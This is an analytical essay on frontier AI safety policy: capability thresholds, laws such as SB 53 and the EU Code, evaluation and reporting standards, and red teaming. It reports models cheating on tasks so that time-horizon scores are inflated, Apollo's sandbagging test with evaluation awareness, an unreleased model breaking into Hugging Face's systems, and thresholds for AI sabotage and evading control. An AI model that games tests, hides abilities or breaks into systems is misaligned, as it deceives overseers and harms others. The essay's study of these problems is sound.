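The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered the three detailed policies that existed before the Seoul summit, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three had capability thresholds and conditions for halting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the December 2025 edition, covered twelve policies. All twelve promised safeguards on deployment, some form of oversight and future updates, but only nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. As more companies adopted policies,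 a smaller share of the policies included the parts that could stop a model.

Even companies that had thresholds defined them differently. The table shows how five of these companies defined a dangerous level of help with biological weapons in the policies that METR compared in December 2025.

| Company and level | Who gets the help | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them make or obtain and use a weapon |
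| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Help them create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Add to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with no generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | People with medium skills, or experts | Help the first group with a known threat, or the experts with a new one |
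| G42 | Someone with introductory biology | Enable them to develop a weapon, or help design a much more damaging one |

The 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition matters because it is fixed. If a company instead compared each new model with the best tools already available, including other AI models, every model might add only a little and none would cross the threshold. Google DeepMind's baseline has much the same effect, but Anthropic, Microsoft and G42 specify no baseline in these definitions.

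METR presents its comparison as a description of the policies, not an endorsement, but anyone drafting a new policy can use the comparison's nine common elements as a checklist. METR's *Published company policies* also includes example drafts, one of them called a "Safety and Security Framework", the EU Code's name for the document it requires.

### Thresholds in European and American law

The EU Code of Practice turned company thresholds into "systemic risk tiers". For each risk, a signatory must define "measurable" tiers "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory can add other measures, such as estimates of risk or of how a model tends to behave.

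The Code's clause about a tier not yet reached resembles Anthropic's earlier promise to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic dropped that promise in March 2025 because it no longer thought that models' abilities fell naturally into levels. Four months later, the Code required something similar of every signatory, including Anthropic. The resemblance is more distinctive than a general reference to thresholds, but drafters who wanted companies to plan ahead could have thought of the clause independently.

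The Code may also be stricter about what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Campos notes that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed temporary safeguards if the permanent ones were not ready. He reads the Code as ruling this out, since signatories should not deploy a model whose risk is unacceptable.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law uses the same terms as the company policies but does not include their promise to stop. It lets the developer choose the thresholds and does not dictate what the developer must do when a model crosses one.

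The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

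New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and largely adopted California's definition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic has since used California's figures in a draft proposal for a federal law, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

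These figures define an amount of harm, but the developer still has to work out how good at biology or hacking a model must be before it could cause that much. The legal threshold is also far lower than Anthropic's own. In Anthropic's policy, "catastrophic risk" refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a separate document deals with the legal definitions. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the gravest risks. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate framework for California and the EU. But California enforces only the framework that a developer publishes under the law, so using a separate document may also prevent the state from enforcing a company's more ambitious promises.

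It is hard to establish how much credit evaluators deserve for these laws. Anthropic (2026) claims that the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. The company has an interest in saying so, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI by Williams and Freund, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three. Markus Anderljung, who helped draft the Code as one of its chairs, commented on the analysis. If these accounts are right, METR's idea reached the law mainly through the companies that adopted it.

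### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 (2026), which dropped the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version still has a table of capability thresholds, each with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to implement the first set whatever its competitors do, and thinks the whole industry should implement the second. It writes of the second set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

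Anthropic mainly argues that overall risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that the safeguards it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a report in which RAND judged that the highest standard of protection for a model's weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

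The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The original version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, but Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. Every promise was therefore conditional, and Anthropic did not correct people who believed otherwise.

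Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development. It will do so if it is clearly in the lead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In April 2026 it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which commits it to very little.

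Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about a promise than to leave in place one it would not honour in practice, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. They also value the new risk reports, which must cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. These are fair points about Anthropic, but the change is more worrying for standards in general. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that others will weaken their promises without adding similar reports. No evaluator could have prevented the change, because Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy.

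Anthropic also changed the thresholds themselves. It had planned to strengthen its safeguards when a model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. In version 3.0, the threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised this threshold twice more by July, and conceded in the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, less than six months before OpenAI warned about Astra. But it added a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage safety work inside a company, which is much closer to what METR and Apollo study.

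OpenAI had made a similar cut earlier, in April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Thezvi agreed that society would have to respond to persuasive AI, but did not accept that this excused OpenAI. The EU Code still requires its signatories, including OpenAI, to address harmful manipulation, and a company cannot remove a threshold from a shared text on its own.

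### Where thresholds stand in late 2026

A threshold can still change what a company does, as it did with Astra, but some of the year's most important pauses did not follow from one. OpenAI slowed its training in August because of Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Nine months after withdrawing its pledge, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. It did not claim that a model had crossed a threshold.

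OpenAI is extending its framework beyond release decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Anthropic moved in the same direction when it began asking for a "strong argument" at each threshold instead of a fixed list of controls. At both companies, a threshold increasingly requires the developer to justify itself and no longer determines exactly what it must do.

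On 30 November both companies called for thresholds that would apply to everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. It would base these largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would make the first one depend on whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity has serious problems as a threshold, although it looks more objective than a phrase such as "significantly help". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity is not tied to a threat model either, so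 a score does not show whether a model can, for example, hack a power grid.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The proposal resembles a commitment Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also bind the company's competitors. It fits Anthropic's argument about collective action and partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that the company was not pushing hard enough for regulation.

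Congress may not agree. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Stanton expects that the White House could resist new rules (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. His ban would also set a capability threshold, but developers could not pass it regardless of their safeguards.

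### Objections to thresholds

Critics complain that thresholds are vague. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and its Critical one extremely high. Anthropic also found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

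Tying thresholds to benchmark scores, as xAI and Magic largely do, would make them more exact. Microsoft prefers descriptions in words because the science is young and models differ. A score is easier to check, but it can become outdated quickly, and a model can reach it without becoming dangerous. Publishing the scenario behind each threshold is a more promising remedy. Campos observes that companies other than Meta almost never do this, so outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold is too high. He expects the EU Code to make published scenarios more common.

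Developers can also handle vague thresholds by acting when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed one, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did when it activated stronger safeguards in May 2025. This works well when the safeguards are not too burdensome, but less well when the required response is a pause. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

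A second objection is that developers set the thresholds, choose most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. At OpenAI, an internal group approves the company's threat models. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold under Anthropic's old policy could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

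It made sense to let developers set the first thresholds because, as defenders of the practice usually argue, they know their models best and nobody else was writing thresholds in 2023. Those are weak grounds for leaving the decision with them, and Anthropic seems to agree. Its policy recommends that third parties eventually determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are adequate. The California and New York laws do not go that far. They make a company's thresholds public, and California's SB 53 makes the company follow its framework, but neither state sets a level of ability that a model may not exceed.

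Evaluators worry most that a model may cross a threshold before any test shows it. In 2024 METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that "the evals are not ready". METR responded by testing with a margin. If a model came nowhere near replicating itself even with strong elicitation, METR's researchers could be fairly confident that a slightly stronger model would fail too. Barnes warned that this confidence would shrink as models improved.

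Developers have found it hard to put a number on that margin. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, but the company removed it in 2024 because the science could not support a precise figure. It also extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. The longer interval also increased the risk that a model could cross a threshold unnoticed between assessments.

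A model can also do serious damage without reaching the threshold. An unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was not Astra, another unreleased model and the first that OpenAI designated as Critical. Under OpenAI's framework, a model below Critical needed security controls during development, but not the full safeguards required for a Critical one. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This threshold is much lower, and OpenAI can apply it without first proving that a model is dangerous.

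## Rules for measuring and reporting

A capability threshold is only as exact as the test used to apply it. If a rule specifies only a score, a developer can choose questions, tools and a scoring method that keep its model below the threshold.

### The main documents and who shaped them

Evaluators contributed to all five of the main documents that limit this freedom, but in different ways. Evaluators outside government contributed most to STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Four of its eight authors worked at METR or SecureBio, and McCaslin and colleagues also consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a poor test.

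Government institutes wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a publication of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to help third-party evaluators. They completed it in July 2026. It draws on the UK institute's approach to elicitation and refers readers to METR's protocol for testing agents. Its bibliography includes a paper on analysing test logs co-written by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo.

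The Network's guidance also builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft NIST released in January 2026. CAISI based the draft partly on its experience testing frontier models with American AI companies. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, presents their findings on the reliability of AI agents. CAISI does not plan to publish the comments, so it will be hard to tell which evaluators changed the final version.

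Many of the lessons in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) come from tests that METR, Apollo and the UK institute ran, though it has no outside authors. OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform national and international standards. If it does, evaluators' findings will reach those standards through a developer, much as METR's idea of capability thresholds seems to have reached the law.

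METR also took part in drafting the EU Code, the only one of the five with a direct link to binding law. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (another tester could repeat the work and get the same result). A company would need more detailed guidance to work out how to meet these goals.

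The table compares the Network's guidance, which follows NIST's draft on many points, with OpenAI's playbook and STREAM.

| | International Network | OpenAI | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Define it precisely beforehand | State what kind of claim the test supports | Give the threat model and the results that would rule a danger in or out |
| Elicitation | Tune on separate questions and record each change | Use the strongest credible setup for a capability claim | Describe the techniques and any active safeguards |
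| Budget | Balance thoroughness against cost | Report attempts, time, computing and cost | No separate item in the checklist |
| Scoring | Use the same criteria for every model | Check for cheating and explain its effect on the score | Describe the grading and how far graders agree |
| Uncertainty | Give standard errors or intervals | Call the score a lower bound if it is still rising | Give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs |
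| Interpretation | Out of scope | Explain how well the result supports the claim | State conclusions and what would prove them wrong |

The Network's guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly sets of questions with automatic grading. It leaves out studies of human users, tests of safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. It leaves most problems specific to testing agents to other documents, although OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber depends on what a model can do by itself in real systems. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will give particular attention to agents next.

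### Defining what a test measures

Testers first have to agree on the construct, the specific ability they want to measure. The Network asks them to define it before testing, acknowledge what they have left out, and explain why success on the test is relevant to the real world.

DualChem, a test Scale AI developed with CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), shows why the last step is difficult. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much "uplift", or additional help, a novice gets from a model.

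Accuracy on written questions is at best a proxy for uplift, because a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or lack the skill to act on it. A human uplift study measures uplift more directly by comparing people who use the model with people who have only the usual tools, such as internet search. The two methods could easily give different results for the same model, so a rule that refers to "significant uplift" should specify which kind of evidence counts. NIST published a separate draft on uplift evaluations, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is accepting comments until 22 February.

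Readers may not even be able to tell from a test's name what it measures. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, to an open-ended format when testing its model o3. This made the test harder and more realistic, but the results were no longer comparable with scores on the original. Under STREAM, developers should report the type of question and the scoring method.

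Testers must also decide whether to measure a model or the whole system that customers use. The Network left this question open, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute has since addressed it. According to AISI, the Singapore institute recommends building realistic test environments and measuring both a system's result and how the system reached it.

### Elicitation, tools and budget

Testers who agree on what to measure can still differ in how thoroughly they test for it. In a UK AISI test of hacking skills, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI reports that performance was still rising at the largest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what the model could do, and even the score at 100 million tokens was only a lower bound.

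The scaffolding, which OpenAI calls a harness, also affects how capable a model appears in tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in its own hacking tests when the scaffolding used compaction, which preserves relevant information during a long task.

Whether testers should all use the same setup depends on the purpose of the test. The Network says scoring criteria should always be the same, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI similarly says that a comparison between models needs a fixed budget and a shared setup, or a fixed set of setups chosen in advance, while a claim about the limits of one model's ability needs the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build.

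Most capability thresholds need a test setup tailored to each model, because they concern what a determined person could do with the model. But a tailored setup is harder for a second tester to reproduce. A standard could require two runs, one with a shared setup that others can repeat and a stronger one with a tailored setup whose details are recorded.

OpenAI asks outside evaluators to include at least one baseline run using Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because many users will work with the model that way. It also gives OpenAI some influence over the evaluators' methods, which is acceptable as long as Codex remains a minimum and evaluators can use something better.

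Strong elicitation can also make a result look too good. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on certain questions, its score on those questions no longer shows how it would do on others. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Testers explore with two to five questions, tune their methods on 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large test could use a smaller share for tuning.

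All this is expensive, and the Network left open what evaluators should prioritise when they cannot do everything. France's institute, INESIA, recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform. AISI says it begins with light tests and goes deeper if they show any sign of a problem. That is sensible for a small organisation, but a rule should not let a developer stop after a light test finds nothing, because such a test is much better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out.

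### Scoring and uncertainty

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of ten, for an average score of 10%. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success as solving the task, the chance of solving it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI therefore suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. At $50 an attempt, this model would cost an attacker an average of $500 per success, which may be cheap for a serious criminal.

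Many tests now use a second AI model to grade the answers. The Network recommends comparing these grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and STREAM's criteria include whether the developer did this. The comparison can reveal consistent grading errors that repeated runs would not. For instance, a grader that counts cautious answers as refusals will make a model seem safer than it is in every run.

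Random variation is a separate problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model might well score differently on a similar set of questions. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses this uncertainty, runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scored 87% might not really be better.

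The interval around a score matters for any rule with a numerical threshold. If the threshold were 85%, the first model's score would be below it, but the interval would extend above it. The rule would have to specify whether the developer may rely on the score itself or must show that the whole interval is below the threshold. The second option is more cautious and gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests, since more questions produce a narrower interval.

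It also conflicts with the advice to hold back questions for the final score. A 100-question test might leave only 25 for this. If a model answered 21 correctly, the interval would run from about 65% to 94%, which is too wide to settle most disputes about a threshold. Small specialist tests, which are common in biology, may not have enough questions for both strong elicitation and a precise result.

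NIST proposes a more sophisticated treatment in a separate publication, AI 800-3. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider range of questions they represent. To estimate both, NIST recommends considering statistical models that account for differences between questions, such as difficulty. NIST tried this approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and reports that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Safety rules usually concern the wider kind of accuracy, because attackers will not limit themselves to a benchmark's questions.

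### What testers should report

Readers can check few of these choices unless the tester reports them. McCaslin and colleagues complain that model reports, which developers publish when they release a model, often omit basic details of method. Some give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which may make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. STREAM therefore asks for the exact version tested and the safeguards active at the time.

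STREAM also includes questions about judgement that the more technical documents mostly leave out. Developers should state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they wrote this down before the test. They should also describe any notable disagreement about the results and say how much time staff had to interpret them before release. Reporting the time is useful because even a careful test has little value if the results arrive the night before a fixed launch date.

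OpenAI's recommendations overlap with STREAM's on the tested system and elicitation, but go further on budgets and on checks for anything that could distort the score. Those checks include looking for unsolvable tasks and counting how often a model refused to answer. ISED adds that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, such as a relationship with the developer.

Full disclosure would sometimes be dangerous. Test questions about weapons may contain the information a standard is supposed to protect, and a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard would help others do the same. ISED recommends publishing a general description of such tests and sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent party, such as a government institute, should see the withheld details and that the model report should include a statement from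 that party. Their approach is better for public trust, because readers learn that someone outside the company has checked the details they cannot see.

### A worked example: the time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon shows how much can depend on a single scoring rule. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon may need only minutes for a task that would take a skilled human two hours.

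METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths, scores its attempts and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and P is one half. To let readers compare models, METR uses the same tasks, scoring and fitting method for all the models it reports together, with a small set of reusable scaffolds.

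Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours. No real law contains this rule. In June 2026 METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours. The figures differ because of how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR does not consider any of them robust. The rule would not apply to the model at 11.3 hours, but it would at either of the other figures.

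The way cheating is scored can change a model's estimated time horizon. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, so its time horizon must be shorter than their length. Excluding the four cheating attempts gives three successes out of six, or 50%, which puts the horizon exactly at that length. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. When a test has few very long tasks, the estimate beyond them depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and small changes in scoring can move it a long way.

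GPT-5.4 is a similar case to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 hours when METR accounted for successes that depended on cheating. A rule with a 10-hour threshold would have had the same problem with that model.

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures reflects that the model did not do the task, but it might have been able to do so without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with an ability it has not demonstrated. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. It would be better to close the loophole, for example by cutting off internet access or removing a file that contains the solution, and run the task again. The Network recommends such precautions.

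If new runs are impossible, a cautious legislature could require safeguards whenever any reasonable scoring method puts a model over the threshold. This rule would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would sometimes burden a model that is less capable than it appears. The legislature should choose its rule before anyone sees the scores.

### Why written methods expire

Even a complete method can become useless while the rule that contains it remains in force. One cause is saturation, when models do so well on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge have nearly reached that point, but a law that named them would still require developers to run them.

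Publishing a test can also spoil it, because its questions may enter the training data of later models. ISED thinks evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of the questions. Scale kept DualChem's data private for the same reason, and NIST's blind-test programme takes a similar approach. However, outsiders cannot check a private test for faulty questions. ISED suggests that impartial third parties should hold the private questions, a role for which Scale is an awkward choice because of its training-data business.

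Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder problem. The model might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (known to researchers as sandbagging). Either way, its score would be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere. New questions would not solve this if the model could still tell that they were part of a test.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting the model know that a high score might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly, so it did not appear to be holding back. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found that 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of comparison samples without the sandbagging setup. The correct answers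 are reassuring, but the model may have answered honestly because it suspected a test.

OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning since GPT-5, but this helps only if the model's suspicion appears in its reasoning. The International Network warns that awareness may be present even without explicit statements, and lists how to measure unspoken awareness as an open research question. White-box access may eventually help. For now, the Network asks evaluators to report any awareness they observe and discuss how it might affect the result, but this doesn't tell a regulator whether to accept the test.

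The guidance is thinnest for tests of how a model tends to behave. Evaluation awareness matters most in these tests, because a model can behave well whenever its situation looks like a test. Neither the Network's guidance nor STREAM covers them, and OpenAI's playbook leaves open how third parties should evaluate misalignment.

Evaluators can keep a method current by revising it and numbering each version. METR did this with Time Horizon 1.1, which added tasks and moved the tests from its own Vivaria platform to the UK institute's Inspect. It also retested models on the new setup so that readers could still compare them. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard, STREAM, "version 1" and expect to update it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, partly to learn which recommendations are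 hard to follow and to help improve later versions.

However, a threshold of forty hours may represent a different level of ability when the tasks change. A law that referred to the latest version of the tasks would let METR change the legal threshold whenever it changed them, while a law that named one version would soon be out of date. A regulator could avoid both problems by adopting each new version separately, after retesting some older models and adjusting the threshold to match.

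A rule can instead set out principles and leave the choice of tests to evaluators. The EU Code does this by requiring validity and reproducibility and referring to the "state of the art". ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage developers to game them. Principles last longer than fixed tests, but they leave more room for testers to reach different results. They work best with a detailed, versioned method, where developers must follow the method or explain publicly why they used another.

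## Red teaming as a requirement

Red teams look for failures that nobody has listed in advance, so they decide what to try as they go. This makes red teaming hard to write into a rule. Drafters can easily require it, but it is much harder to specify how long the testers must search and what a developer may conclude if they find nothing.

### From a practice to a clause

In August 2023, leading AI companies let visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, attack their language models. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, described the event as the first public assessment of its kind. Less than three months later, President Biden signed an order that defined AI red teaming and gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for it.

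*Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Department of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report their red-teaming results, but it did not require them to red-team their models. Until NIST's guidance was ready, the reports had to cover "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

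That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary framework. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, companies that take part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, but there could be gaps if major developers decline to join.

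European law is stricter. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists red teaming only as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, human uplift studies and simulations. But it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and tests of how well safeguards withstand deliberate attack. These two requirements correspond to Bogen's two aims for red teaming, and a regulator could check them more easily than a general promise to "red-team" a model.

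HackerOne sells security testing by outside hackers. In *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, it says the final text of the Code reflects many of its comments on red teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The Code recommends bug bounties for monitoring models after release and for checking a company's own systems. However, more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the drafting, and all three practices were already common in computer security, so the drafters might well have included them without HackerOne's comments.

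### What the definitions leave out

NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, contains the most detailed American description of red teaming still in use. NIST calls red teaming "an evolving practice" and advises organisations to analyse the results further before relying on them for decisions.

ISO/IEC is working on a document devoted entirely to red teaming, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. It joined the work programme in April 2025 as a planned technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. In August 2026, the project page *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage. According to the published scope, the document will include definitions, methods and reporting procedures, but the scope itself does not yet contain a definition.

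| Document | What red teaming means | Who does it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | A structured search for flaws in an AI system | Usually a dedicated team using adversarial methods | How long to search, and whether the team must be independent |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Finding harmful behaviour and how it could occur, and stress-testing safeguards | The public, experts, a mixture, or people working with AI | Which team suits which risk, and what result should delay a release |
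| EU Code | No definition, only an example of adversarial testing | Qualified evaluators inside and outside the company | What counts as red teaming |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Still to come | Not specified in the scope | Whether catastrophic risks need different methods |

The executive order defined red teaming unusually broadly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that the term traditionally means imitating an attacker to test an organisation's security. Under the order, the testing did not have to concern security or involve an attack. Staff who worked through a list of questions to look for discriminatory answers could have called this red teaming, as could chemists who tried to get weapons advice out of a model.

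The EU Code uses "red teaming" in two senses. In its measure on evaluations, red teaming is a way to test a model. In its appendix on security, it is a way to check who can get into a company's networks and buildings, which is closer to the traditional meaning. A company could do the second kind without learning anything about how its model behaves.

A requirement to red-team needs to specify which version of the system to test, which harm to look for, how much time and access the testers get, what counts as a successful attack, and how the developer must respond to one. A few employees testing for an afternoon could have met the executive order's definition of red teaming. The Code comes closest to specifying all this because its general rules for evaluations cover testers' time, access and qualifications, and describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But it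 lets the company define a successful attack.

### Specialists and the public

The term is vague partly because it covers two traditions. One comes from computer security and, more recently, weapons expertise. A few specialists look for a way to cause a particular severe harm, and often keep the details secret. This tradition gives standards a specific description of the attacker. The Code, for example, describes a typical non-state attacker on a company's systems as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It also says that model testers should match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

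The other tradition is the public exercise, which usually looks for everyday harms such as bias and false information. It is often unclear what counts as harm in these exercises, and the best judges may be ordinary speakers of a language or members of the group concerned. This tradition contributes rules about who should take part and how to decide whether an answer is harmful.

The executive order combined the two traditions. Its definition of red teaming mentioned "harmful or discriminatory outputs", which public exercises are suited to finding, but its interim reporting duty mainly covered the dangers that specialists test for.

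SeedAI, AI Village and Rumman Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence organised the best-known public red-teaming exercise, held at DEF CON in 2023. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, and Scale AI built the testing platform (Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Contestants had 50 minutes to work on 21 tasks (*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*). Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, on topics from hacking to misinformation (OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*).

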